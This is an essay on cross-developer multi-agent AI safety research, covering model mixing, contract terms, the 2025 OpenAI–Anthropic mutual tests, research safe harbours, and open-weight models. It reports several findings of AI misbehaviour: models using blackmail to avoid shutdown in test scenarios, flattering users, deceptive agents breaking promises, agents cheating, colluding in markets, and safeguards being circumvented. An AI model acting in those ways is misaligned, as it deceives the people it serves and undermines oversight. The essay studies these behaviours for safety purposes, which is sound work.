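If two agents each miss a flaw 10% of the time and fail independently, both miss it 1% of the time. If their failures are perfectly correlated, both miss it 10% of the time, so the second agent adds nothing. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 5.5% of the time. A pair of models from different companies is safer than two equally good copies of one model only if the pair's failures are less correlated than the copies' failures.

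The most direct test of this idea had discouraging results. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, by researchers from Apple and two universities, compared same-model teams with teams that mixed models. The teams wrote code, screened job applicants and reviewed scientific papers, and the researchers ran each set-up ten times for five rounds.

In the coding task, one agent wrote a program and four others reviewed it. Review cut the overall rate of security flaws by up to half. But over the rounds, some flaws, such as unsafe web redirects, became more common in code that the reviewers considered ready to use. Models from different companies missed many of the same flaws. The researchers then tested all six ways of pairing three models as writer and reviewer, and the problem persisted.

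Mixing models didn't stop bias from spreading either. In the hiring task, the researchers told one agent to favour stereotypical candidates for two rounds. The other agents picked up the bias and kept it after the instruction ended, even when each agent ran on a different model. In the mixed peer-review teams, the gap between the scores of favoured and disfavoured research fields still widened.

If this holds generally, it favours the developers' side, because a developer that finds its own model's blind spots has also found many of its rivals'. However, all the models were open-weight, from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Nvidia, and Claude, GPT and Gemini might differ more from each other. Ten runs can also easily miss a modest improvement, so a problem that persisted may still have become somewhat smaller. And researchers needed several companies' models to discover that the blind spots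 were shared.

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) included closed models in its study of how groups of agents converge on similar research ideas. In the main experiments, every agent ran on the same model. To check that the results weren't specific to using a single model, the study also tested groups of three agents running on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote 1,375 proposals. Checking findings from cheaper same-model experiments is a good use of mixed groups. However, a lack of variety in research ideas is very different from a safety failure.

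Mixing also brings a risk, since each extra supplier is another that an attacker might compromise. If each supplier's model has a 2% chance of being compromised, a group that uses five suppliers has a 9.6% chance of including at least one compromised model. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) studies this trade-off by putting a malicious agent into debates among honest ones, and warns against assuming that mixed panels are always safer or always more dangerous. A company that runs all its agents on one model is less likely to have a compromised agent, but if that model is compromised, all the company's agents are compromised too.

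### How many studies isolate the effect of mixing

Most of these studies set out to answer other questions, and their designs suit those questions.

| Study | Which agents interacted | Amount of repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Akkil and colleagues | Same-model towns and a mixed town | Several runs of each, with figures from one |
| Compassion in Machine Learning | Six models, nearly always with a Claude colleague | 30 conversations per model and set-up |
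| Ying and colleagues | Same-model pairs, apart from one unexplained figure | 49 tasks per model |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Same-model teams, all on Anthropic models | About 30 runs per set-up |
| Cobben and colleagues | None live; mixed pairs calculated from separate answers | 1,535 scenarios |
| Vaid | Same-model teams; other models saw planted cheats | Usually 84 agents per condition |
| *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* | Same-model and mixed teams, all open-weight | 10 runs per set-up |

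Only one of the seven papers, *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, isolates the effect of mixing models on safety failures in live groups and states how many times it repeated its runs. It used no closed models, so none of the seven does this for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which most deployed agents run on. Akkil and colleagues come closest, and would come much closer if they published the results of every run.

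The missing experiment wouldn't be especially large. Researchers could give Vaid's programming problems to teams of four, with zero to four agents running Claude Opus 5.5 and the rest running GPT-5.6 Luna. With 93 teams for each of the five combinations and three rounds of work, they would need 5,580 agent sessions, just over a quarter as many as in Vaid's study. If Luna agents cheated as often beside Claude agents as beside other Luna agents, and Claude agents stayed as honest as they were on their own, testing the two companies' models together would have shown nothing about cheating that testing them separately didn't.

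## Contract terms and commercial rivalry

The natural next step from Vaid's study is to run a live team of Claude and GPT agents, which requires accounts with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies' contracts forbid customers to use the models to build a competitor. A university can usually agree to that readily, but a rival developer can't, because it builds competing models.

In the invented example of two safety teams, contract terms and rivalry might cut the developer's output from 3 cross-developer results a year to 1. The contracts give some idea of whether so large a fall is realistic, as does the experience of OpenAI and Anthropic, which tested each other's models in summer 2025 and were publicly disputing access within weeks.

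### The terms of five companies

In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the rules that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI set for users in November 2025. Anthropic's were the most detailed. Google's were broad and scattered over several documents, so it took work to find the ones that applied to Gemini. Davidson and colleagues conclude that researchers often have to guess what a company's rules mean and assume that the company would agree.

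Business contracts cover training, publication and suspension in more detail. The table below compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, SpaceXSI's 2026 *Terms of Service* and DeepSeek's 2025 terms for software developers. SpaceXSI, long known as xAI, develops Grok.

| Company | Training models on outputs | Getting around safeguards | Publishing results | Location of customers |
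|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No competing models without approval | Usage policy applies | No general bar | Supported regions only |
| OpenAI | No competing models, with narrow exceptions | Barred | Research publications welcome | Supported countries only |
| Google | No competing models | Barred | Output of some preview models must stay private | Available regions only |
| SpaceXSI | No AI systems of any kind, unless an order form allows it | Acceptable use policy applies | "Performance information" is confidential | Nobody under US sanctions |
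| DeepSeek | Allowed | Conduct rules apply | Academic research allowed | No promise that the service is available |

OpenAI's agreement is the oldest of the American ones, but the company's *Business terms*, online in June 2026, contain the same ban on competing models. ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*, an automated record of changes to Google's terms, shows that the March 2026 version was still in place in October.

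Companies can make exceptions to most of these rules. Anthropic can approve a use that its terms otherwise forbid, SpaceXSI can write permission into an order form, and an order form with OpenAI overrides the rest of the agreement. A research team with a good reputation or a large budget may be able to negotiate an exception, and so may a rival developer with something to offer in return.

### Rules that mainly restrain rivals

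Anthropic has the broadest rule on competition. Customers may not use its models to build a competing product or service, train a competing model, or help anyone else do either. OpenAI's and Google's rules cover only competing models. None of the three clauses defines what counts as competing.

Such rules are probably meant mainly to stop distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing this. In *Unpacking DeepSeek*, a University of Michigan interview about the accusation, the interviewee calls distillation normal practice when the stronger model's licence permits it, and notes that OpenAI's terms forbid it. DeepSeek, by contrast, lists distillation among the permitted uses of its own models.

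The rules also make it harder for a developer to repair its own model after a cross-developer experiment, which is the best reason for it to run one. Suppose Anthropic runs a market in which GPT agents repeatedly cheat Claude agents. If Anthropic then trains Claude on the transcripts, it is using OpenAI's output to develop a competing model. Its engineers might instead use the transcripts to work out what went wrong and then write their own training examples, or have one Claude agent play the cheat. That is easier to defend, but a strict reading of OpenAI's clause could still cover it because the output helped to develop the model.

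Even running the experiment is awkward for a developer. A company that compares its next model with Claude learns whether the new model is safe, but also where it must improve to win Claude's customers. Davidson and colleagues note that companies building AI systems may find it hard to benchmark against OpenAI's or Anthropic's models without breaking those providers' terms. A university can run the same comparison, and nobody is likely to accuse it of building a competitor because it has no model to sell.

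### Rules that bind universities as well

Other clauses apply to every customer. OpenAI forbids customers from bypassing its safety mitigations, and that clause makes no exception for research. In November 2025, all five companies had some rule against abuse of their platforms, and these rules often covered breaching a model's guardrails. Davidson and colleagues therefore think the terms would prohibit independent research on how easily guardrails fail, however valuable the research.

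They also found terms that could limit experiments with human participants. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek restrict passing off a chatbot as a person, and Anthropic also prohibits deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions. An experiment like Project Deal, in which everyone knew that agents were doing the trading, should comply with these rules, but one that tested whether people bargain differently when they think the seller is human might not. The source of funding can matter too. OpenAI requires approval for national security uses, and Davidson and colleagues expect this to rule out its models for many projects with military funding.

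Regional rules affect companies and universities alike. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have long left mainland China off the lists of places where they offer their models. A team in Beijing that follows the rules can therefore study how DeepSeek agents interact with each other but can't add Claude, GPT or Gemini, while a team in London can use all four. Outside researchers as a group may be freer than developers to mix models, but this is much less true of those in China, where several of the leading open-weight models are developed.

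#### Suspension and liability

A mixed experiment also needs every company involved to keep supplying its model. Anthropic can suspend a customer if it reasonably believes the customer has broken its rules, and can end the contract without giving a reason on 30 days' notice. SpaceXSI can also end a contract on 30 days' notice. It usually has to give customers at least two business days to fix a problem before suspending them, but it can block individual inputs and outputs without warning. DeepSeek reserves the right to judge violations itself, close accounts without notice and announce what it has done.

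If one company suspends a university's access halfway through a study of four companies' agents, the remaining runs no longer test the same market. The team can finish the study with the other three companies' agents or start again. Anthropic can change its terms by posting new ones 30 days in advance, which is a short time in a two-year research project.

The financial risk is usually small. Anthropic and OpenAI normally limit what each side can owe the other to the customer's payments over the previous 12 months, so a team that spent $5,000 would risk about $5,000. Neither limit covers claims by third parties, and OpenAI's also excludes gross negligence and wilful misconduct. SpaceXSI has a similar limit, but it doesn't apply to breaches of confidentiality or of the acceptable use policy. A small research group that committed either breach could in theory owe far more than it had paid.

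### One experiment taken through the terms

Suppose a British university runs a simulated market for a month, with agents built on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The researchers keep a full log, publish it with their results, and then use the transcripts to train a small open-weight model to negotiate.

**Running the market.** The university can buy access to all four models. Each agent's messages become input for the other three, which the contracts generally allow because customers own the output of Claude, GPT and Grok, and Google makes no claim to Gemini's. But under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2025), the company used free-service customers' submissions to improve its own technology, except for customers in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. An American team using the free service would be giving Google Claude's and GPT's messages as possible training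 data. This could breach Anthropic's ban on helping a third party train a competing model, so the team should pay for Gemini.

Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* forbid Google Cloud customers to share the output of some preview models, which are offered before a full release, with third parties without written permission. In a mixed market, a Gemini agent using one of these previews would breach that rule with its first message to Claude unless the researchers had permission. Google exempts a list of models on its agent platform, including Gemini 3 Flash, so researchers have to check both the model and the service through which they bought it.

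The terms of an ordinary business account normally allow researchers to keep the log. OpenAI's *Education terms*, however, forbid users to extract output automatically, so a university shouldn't collect its data through accounts meant for teaching. Google's 2025 terms also didn't let customers copy, analyse or learn from answers that Gemini had based on Google Search, except for a few purposes such as keeping a user's chat history. If the Gemini agent looked up prices this way, keeping the complete log that a good study needs could break the terms. The researchers could avoid the problem by giving all the agents the same search tool from another supplier, which would also make the comparison fairer.

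**Publishing.** Grok's terms make it doubtful that the university may publish all its results. Under its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research publications about its models, including work on their weaknesses, and asks researchers to report security problems to the company. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, the transcripts are the customer's confidential information, which the customer is free to reveal. But SpaceXSI treats "performance information" about its services as confidential. Although the university owns what its Grok agents wrote, the finding that they made less money than the Claude agents, or cheated more often, seems to count as performance information.

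Researchers may never face a complaint over this. In September 2026, the month before the current SpaceXSI terms took effect, Andon Labs published Grok 4.7's average balances in its vending contest and reported misconduct by the model. SpaceXSI may not intend the clause to cover such results, may not enforce it, or may have given permission. But a university lawyer reviewing the contract before a study begins can't rely on any of these possibilities and would probably want something in writing.

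SpaceXSI's customers must not let anyone else train an AI system on Grok's output, so publishing the transcripts under a licence that allows any use would arguably break the contract. A licence that allows only research and excludes training is safer but makes the data less useful.

All four companies' terms now restrict training the model. SpaceXSI forbids it for any AI system, even one that doesn't compete with Grok. For the other three companies, it depends on whether a small negotiating model competes with theirs. A free model that a few economists use is hardly a threat to Gemini, but one that does the same job as a commercial bargaining agent might be, and releasing the weights lets anyone use it that way.

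OpenAI allows customers to train models that sort or classify data, as long as they don't distribute the models. The university could therefore use GPT's messages to train a private detector of price-fixing. If it released the detector so that other researchers could check its work, this exception would no longer apply, and the university would have to argue that the detector doesn't compete with OpenAI's products.

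A university could run the market with little legal doubt, but publishing is doubtful for one company's model, and training on the messages is doubtful for all four. If OpenAI had run the same market, even that first step would have been doubtful, because OpenAI would have been buying access to Claude while developing a competitor to it. Adding a DeepSeek agent would cause few new problems. Its messages would be the only ones in the log that the researchers could clearly use for training, although they would make little sense without the other agents' replies.

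### The call for a safe harbour

Security experiments, unlike the market just described, require someone to attack a model. For example, to test whether a malicious agent in a market can persuade another company's agent to ignore its safeguards, a researcher has to attempt that persuasion, which several companies' terms forbid.

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers, lawyers, journalists and others signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to suspend or sue researchers who test a system in good faith. The signatories wanted companies to give legal protection to research on safety, security and trustworthiness that follows established rules for reporting flaws. They also wanted independent reviewers to judge researchers' applications for access, so that companies could not choose their own critics or shut out people whose work embarrassed them.

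The signatories had some grounds for concern. Midjourney had repeatedly banned the film artist Reid Southen, who was documenting how readily its image generator reproduced stills from well-known films. A 2025 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reviewed the policies of Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and OpenAI. It found that none of the seven offered comprehensive protection for outside research and that their policies often discouraged it.

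These complaints concern written policies and a few known suspensions. They don't establish how often researchers have lost access or how many dropped a project for fear of losing it, and the second number would be very hard to find out. Davidson and colleagues also analysed documents, and left interviews with researchers for later work.

Companies have since changed some of their policies. OpenAI, which already protected people who report security flaws, extended that protection to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal behind the letter. In June 2026, its *Terms & policies* index listed a disclosure policy that defines good faith in finding and reporting vulnerabilities. In August 2024, Anthropic began inviting selected outsiders to look for ways around its safeguards and paying them for what they found.

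But the contracts have changed less than these programmes suggest. In July 2026, OpenAI's education terms still banned users from bypassing its safeguards, so researchers have to hope that the disclosure policy protects work that the ban forbids. Payment programmes such as Anthropic's cover the attacks that the company has asked for, which may not include one agent manipulating another. In January 2026, Davidson and colleagues were still calling for every company to add standard wording to its terms to permit genuine research with ethical oversight.

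A safe harbour is harder to obtain for experiments that mix agents from different companies. A researcher who attacks only GPT needs one from OpenAI, but a researcher who releases a manipulative agent into a market of Claude, GPT and Gemini agents needs one from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The researcher also needs one from whichever company supplies the manipulative agent, because the experiment requires getting that model to behave badly. If any of these companies refuses, the team is still exposed. A standard clause in every company's contract would therefore help cross-developer research more than research on a single model.

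### The mutual tests of 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published separate reports on the same day in late August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six were already available to customers. Each company used the other's models through the ordinary developer API, and each relaxed some external safeguards on its own models that would have interfered with the tests. An outside team would have needed special permission only for the relaxed safeguards.

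Anthropic tested whether its own models and OpenAI's would flatter users, help with misuse, report wrongdoing by users, protect themselves from shutdown, or undermine oversight. It found that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests, such as making drugs or planning attacks. Every model except o3 flattered users to some degree, and models from both companies sometimes used blackmail in invented situations that gave them a reason to.

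OpenAI's tests covered conflicting instructions, attempts to get around safeguards, false statements of fact, and scheming. The Claude models were good at following their developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but their safeguards were easier to get around than those of o3 and o4-mini. When asked factual questions that were hard to answer without looking anything up, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models declined much less often and got more answers wrong.

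Both reports describe tests of one company's model at a time. Anthropic used a Claude-based auditor that played the part of users and set up difficult situations, so Claude and GPT models exchanged many messages. But the auditor was there to examine the other model, and it had no customer to serve or stake in a bargain. Neither company tested how its own agent and its rival's would treat each other in a shared task, so the exercise was not a cross-developer experiment as defined here.

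It is still useful evidence about rivalry, because each company let its main competitor look for faults in its products and publish the results. Neither report was one-sided, and Anthropic's most striking result was that two of its rival's models behaved at least as well as its own. That makes it harder to dismiss every result a developer publishes about a competitor.

OpenAI also said the companies weren't aiming for exact comparisons, because each had different access to the two sets of models and knew its own far better. A developer that ran a mixed market would have the same problem, but there is a possible remedy. If OpenAI had written the instructions for the GPT agents and Anthropic those for the Claude agents, neither could easily have blamed the other's engineers for the result.

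### Anthropic's withdrawal of access

At the end of July 2025, after the tests but before the reports came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude. *Wired*, which first reported the cutoff on 1 August, said OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing it with its own models on coding, writing and safety-related prompts. At the time, OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.

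A spokesperson for Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had directly violated its terms by using its coding tools ahead of that release. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety was standard in the industry. It said it respected the decision but was disappointed, because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

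Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, later told *TechCrunch* that the withdrawal was unrelated to the joint exercise and had affected a different team. That seems plausible, since both companies went on to publish and the safety teams had finished their tests by then.

Anthropic objected to product development and OpenAI defended evaluation, but the same comparisons can serve both purposes. If GPT-5 had done worse than Claude on prompts about self-harm, OpenAI would have wanted to improve it, which would have made it both safer and more competitive. Whether a test is permitted safety work or forbidden product work therefore depends on why the company ran it, and the company that supplies the model judges that. An experiment on groups of agents from different companies would be especially open to dispute, because knowing how to stop your agents from losing money to Claude is commercially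 valuable.

A university could run and publish the comparisons that *Wired* described, and Anthropic would have little reason to object. This is probably the strongest contractual argument for outside researchers, although it depends on how a company is likely to treat them rather than on any special right in the contract.

### Secrecy about new models

The 2025 tests covered only released models, and rivalry is probably the main reason. An unreleased model's abilities, faults and launch date are useful to a competitor. Companies are careful even with ordinary customers. SpaceXSI, for example, treats any test version it hasn't made public as confidential.

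This limits the experiments that would be most useful to a developer before a launch. Anthropic can learn how its next Claude model behaves towards the GPT model on sale today, but can't easily learn how it will behave towards the one OpenAI will release a month later, even though the two may interact with each other for most of the time they are in use.

An outside body that both companies trusted could test their unreleased models together on machines that neither company could inspect. But it would need access that few outsiders have had, and it would have to keep both companies' secrets.

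### Competition law

Delaney and colleagues also listed antitrust law among the obstacles to joint work by developers. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. European Union law has a similar ban, with an exemption for agreements whose benefits to consumers outweigh the harm to competition. Lawyers worry about what else companies might share or decide during a joint safety test, even though the test itself isn't an agreement to fix prices.

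The risk depends on what the companies do. If OpenAI and Anthropic test models that are already on sale and publish the results, customers learn more and neither company gains much private information about the other. An agreement not to release any agent until it passes a shared test is riskier, because it could delay products and keep out smaller companies that had no say in the test. Exchanging plans for future models or prices would be riskier still. A market experiment requires neither such an agreement nor such an exchange, but one that studies how agents set prices should use invented products and costs so that nobody has a reason to share real ones.

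The two US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, which added to companies' caution by leaving them with less official guidance on what was safe. The mutual tests still went ahead the following summer, so the law didn't prevent this limited kind of cooperation. It may slow down larger projects, though, because lawyers at five companies would have to be satisfied instead of lawyers at two.

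Outside researchers avoid most of this difficulty. A university doesn't compete with OpenAI or Google, and it can buy access to five companies' models and publish a comparison without those companies agreeing on anything. It has to take more care if the companies give it confidential information, because competitors can also break the law by passing sensitive details through a go-between.

### Whether rivalry has proved manageable

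Developers have kept testing each other's models since the dispute. Anthropic's simulations in the summer of 2026 included models from five rivals, which is good evidence that a developer can still get access to many of its rivals' models for safety work. The simulations are weaker evidence of cooperation than the 2025 exercise, because a developer needs only access to test a rival's model on its own, while a mutual test requires both companies to help a rival find faults in their own models.

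A stronger demonstration would be an experiment in which each company set up its own agents, agents from different companies dealt with each other, and the companies agreed beforehand that anyone could publish the transcripts and use them to repair a model. The last condition is the hardest to meet because each company would have to waive the rule that protects it from distillation. The companies could make this easier by limiting the waiver to a fixed set of transcripts, far too small to copy a model from but large enough to show what went wrong.

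The drop from 3 cross-developer results a year to 1 without such an agreement seems too large for experiments on released models, because a developer can usually get the access it needs and the 2025 dispute ended with an explicit offer to keep safety testing open. One result a year is more believable for work on unreleased models, or for projects where the developer wants to train on what it learns. The outside team has a comparative advantage at either rate.

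## What open-weight models allow and where they fall short

A team that runs open-weight models on its own machines can't lose access because a developer suspends its account. It can also keep a model unchanged for years, examine its internal workings and train several agents together, which customers of closed models can't do. But most deployed agents run on closed models, which may behave differently.

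### What downloadable weights add

Companies change and withdraw their closed models. Anthropic deprecated a Claude model during the work on *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026), a replication study that needed more than 3,000 requests, and the researchers had to finish their runs on that model before the deadline. Unannounced changes are harder to deal with. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) warns that providers may update a model or its hidden instructions between runs, which could alter how agents behave. Moonshot AI will retire its K2 service by the end of December, according to Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026), but anyone who has downloaded K2's weights can keep using them.

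A fixed model version matters most when researchers repeat a long experiment. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) put 50 agents with invented personalities and lasting memories on three simulated social platforms. They gave the agents no goal and ran the same world ten times, for 700 hours in total. The agents ran on Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, using 32 H100 chips. Nearly all the agents were in contact with others at first, but they ended up with a few steady partners. Some pairs formed in several runs, more often than chance or the agents' sociability would explain. Of 37 measures, 32 were stable across the ten runs. With a closed model, an unannounced update between runs could have made the results look less repeatable than they were.

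Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company doesn't guarantee a fixed version. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), whose experiments accessed every model through the gateway OpenRouter, notes that different hosts may serve the same model at different numerical precision. A team that wants full control has to run the model itself.

Weights also let researchers study activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), two agents exchanged messages and then chose whether to cooperate. An agent with a deceptive persona broke 83% of its promises to cooperate, compared with 1% for a neutral one. Its private written reasoning didn't reveal that it planned to lie, but its activations differed depending on whether it meant to keep its promise. The researchers recorded these activations as the agent declared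 its move, so the method would give little advance warning. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) altered activations to confirm what made agents cooperate against their own interest in 50-round games.

The experiment in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) required training the agents. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on small Qwen and Llama models that traded in a simulated market. In some runs every trader was a copy of the model in training, so they all changed together. The researchers then forced occasional deviations to see whether the other traders responded as members of a cartel would. The largest of these models had 4 billion parameters, compared with 1.1 trillion for Amazon's Ergo, so it is unclear how far the results apply to frontier agents.

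Training agents together can also make them cooperate unusually well. *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) argues that real cooperation emerges only when all the agents learn at the same time, but notes that agents on a network often have different owners. An experiment on jointly trained agents is therefore a better model of one company's team of agents than of a market where agents with different owners interact.

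### Why large groups are expensive

With either kind of model, the main expense in a large group is often that the agents reread each other's messages. Suppose n agents each write m tokens a round, and each first reads everything from earlier rounds. In round t, the history is n·m·(t − 1) tokens long and n agents read it. Over T rounds, the group therefore reads

n²·m·T(T − 1)/2 tokens.

If 10 agents each write a 200-token message in each of 50 rounds, and reread the whole history every round, they write 100,000 tokens in total but read 24.5 million. With 100 agents, the total read rises to 2.45 billion, because ten times as many agents each read a history ten times as long.

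Solvimon lists OpenAI's closed GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Mistral, a French developer, charges $0.70 for input and $2.10 for output for its open-weight Large 4. The table shows what the agents' input tokens would cost in one run. Output tokens would add at most $10.

| Model and history | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol, full history | $49 | $4,900 |
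| Mistral Large 4, full history | $17 | $1,715 |
| Mistral Large 4, full history with caching | $2.33 | $233 |
| Mistral Large 4, last five rounds only | $3.29 | $329 |

Caching saves so much because 96% of what the agents read is text they have read before. The provider stores its processing of that text, and Mistral charges a tenth of the normal price to reuse it. The same discount would cut the cost of the large Sol run to about $670. Some providers also charge for storing the text.

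Shortening the agents' histories saves a similar amount but doesn't combine well with caching. A cache normally works only if the text is unchanged from the beginning, and dropping the oldest round changes the beginning every time. Agents may also forget something important. In *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), pairs of agents negotiated stably when they saw only the last two turns, but a trader in a market of 100 may need to remember a promise that another agent broke 30 rounds ago.

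Limiting whose messages each agent reads also reduces the cost. If each of 100 agents reads only its own messages and those of six neighbours, as in Vaid's networks, the group reads 171.5 million tokens, which would cost $120 with Large 4 even without caching. The cost then grows in proportion to the number of agents instead of its square. This setup suits a study of how a habit spreads through a network better than a study of an open market.

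Repeating the experiment multiplies all these figures. Comparing 93 mixed groups with 93 same-model groups takes 186 runs. With 100 agents per group, the reading would cost about $911,000 at Sol's full price, or $43,000 using Large 4 with caching. With 10 agents per group, the reading would cost only about $9,100 even with Sol.

Open-weight models aren't always cheap. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI's latest open-weight model, has the same list price as Sol. Running such models independently takes a lot of hardware. The smallest official version of Ergo is 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight current data-centre chips, depending on the type, according to *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026). Many university teams will have to rent an open-weight model from a host, which makes them dependent on an account again.

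### How far open-weight models trail

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. The gap in overall capability was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives later estimates of about seven months for visual reasoning and six to seven for cybersecurity.

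Public tests may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Amazon (2026) found a similar pattern when it released Ergo on 1 December and compared it with other companies' models on public tests and on tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of training.

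| Test (higher is better) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Mistral Large 4 | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, public coding test | 77.9 | 74.2 | 59.1 | 75.2 | 71.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA, public test of professional work | 73.3 | 70.0 | 57.8 | 76.4 | 68.5 |
| Amazon's private software tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | 39.4 | 78.7 | 80.8 |
| Amazon's private very long tasks | 13.1 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 72.6 | 44.9 |

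Kimi beat both closed models on the public coding test, but on very long tasks the best open-weight score was less than half of GPT-6 Astra's and less than a third of Fable's. Amazon has an interest in showing Ergo ahead of Kimi on its private tests, but not in showing Ergo so far behind Fable. The last row is probably the most relevant to experiments in which agents trade or share code for days.

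Still, the best open-weight models are now strong enough for many experiments. On Amazon's private software tasks, Ergo and Kimi both scored well above Claude Opus 4.8's 40.8. Anthropic's August study of agent groups included Opus 4.8, so outsiders can now run similar experiments with agents that are at least as good at software work.

### What the licences allow

Ergo's licence allows research, modification and further training. Cornelißen found no rule in it on using Ergo's output to train other models, a use that closed models' terms restrict. But the licence forbids deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards. Versions with the safeguards removed were circulating within a day of the release, and anyone who uses one breaks the licence. Amazon can't switch off a researcher's copy, but a university that wants to study how one agent might corrupt another would still want a safe harbour.

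Large 4's short licence allows people to use, change, retrain and share the model. The main exception is that businesses that sell access to models need a separate licence for any commercial use (Cornelißen, 2026, *Mistral Large 4*). Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes a similar clause from the licence for Kimi K3, the model before K3.1 Pro. That clause applies to such businesses if they and their affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months.

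These clauses probably target cloud companies, but they also cover Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all sell access to models. A developer could argue that a safety experiment isn't a commercial use. That argument would be weaker if the experiment helped the developer improve a product, whereas a university publishing its results would have little to worry about.

### Whether results carry over to closed models

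A failure that is common in open-weight agents may be rare in closed ones. *Environment Steering* (2026) tested a defence for agents on five open-weight models and left out the leading closed models because the attacks never succeeded against them. Transcripts suggested that the closed models' developers had trained them on similar attacks. A team that tested only open-weight agents could spend months on a problem that closed models no longer have in that form. Closed models might still be vulnerable to new attacks, and the study calls for harder tests to find out.

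An open-weight model can also be a poor substitute for closed models from the same company in experiments on misuse. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that agents running on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, carried out 70% of direct harmful requests and were much less safe than agents running on OpenAI's closed GPT-5.2 in the same software.

Larger comparisons give mixed results on how general the difference is. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), the median rate of safety violations was 23.7% for 26 closed models and 72.8% for 46 open-weight ones. But *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) found no consistent difference in safety between open and closed models. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, ranked behind only the Claude models and ahead of several other closed models.

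*SciHazard* (2026) found that closed models refused 58% of dangerous scientific requests and open-weight models refused 44%, but the answers they did give were similarly harmful on average. This helps explain the disagreement, because a study that counts refusals may find a bigger gap between closed and open-weight models than one that examines their answers. *SciHazard* concludes that a model's safety training matters far more than whether its weights are public.

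These comparisons all measure how models respond to requests or attacks, so they provide little evidence about how agents treat each other. Alisch and colleagues provide more direct evidence by repeating their social world with other models, including Google's closed Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini agents formed more connections and kept more steady partners than the Qwen agents, but made shallower use of the world. Agents running on the open-weight GLM-4.5-Air also formed more connections and kept more partners, so they resembled Gemini more than Qwen on those measures.

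The main findings didn't always carry over between open-weight models either. In the Qwen worlds, pairs that expressed strong, similar emotions or traits at first contact were more likely to become steady partners. This also held in one world of GLM agents but not in ten worlds of Llama 4 Scout agents. Only the original set-up passed the strictest test of whether the same pairs re-formed. In Vaid's study of cheating, the open-weight models behaved more like OpenAI's models than Claude did. The differences therefore go beyond whether a model is open or closed, and researchers should be wary of generalising from any single model.

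Differences in training are a likely reason that models behave differently. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trained agents on games in which players have to work out one another's hidden roles. The training changed the agents' social behaviour in ways that depended on what the researchers rewarded. Developers rarely disclose what they reward, so outsiders can't easily predict which open-weight model will behave most like Claude or GPT.

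Outsiders can instead explore with open-weight models and then check what they find on closed models. For example, they might run thousands of groups of open-weight agents cheaply to find the conditions under which agents collude, then test the two most informative conditions with Claude, GPT and Gemini agents. The cost estimates above suggest that the closed-model tests are affordable for groups of ten. A finding that collusion is possible will probably hold for closed models more often than an estimate of its frequency will.

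The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests using small imitation models for large simulations, but outsiders would find these hard to build. A team would need to collect many of a closed model's answers, and a faithful copy of Claude might well count as a competing model under Anthropic's terms. Developers could build and share imitations of their own models, though they might fear that rivals would learn from them.

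### Developers can download them too

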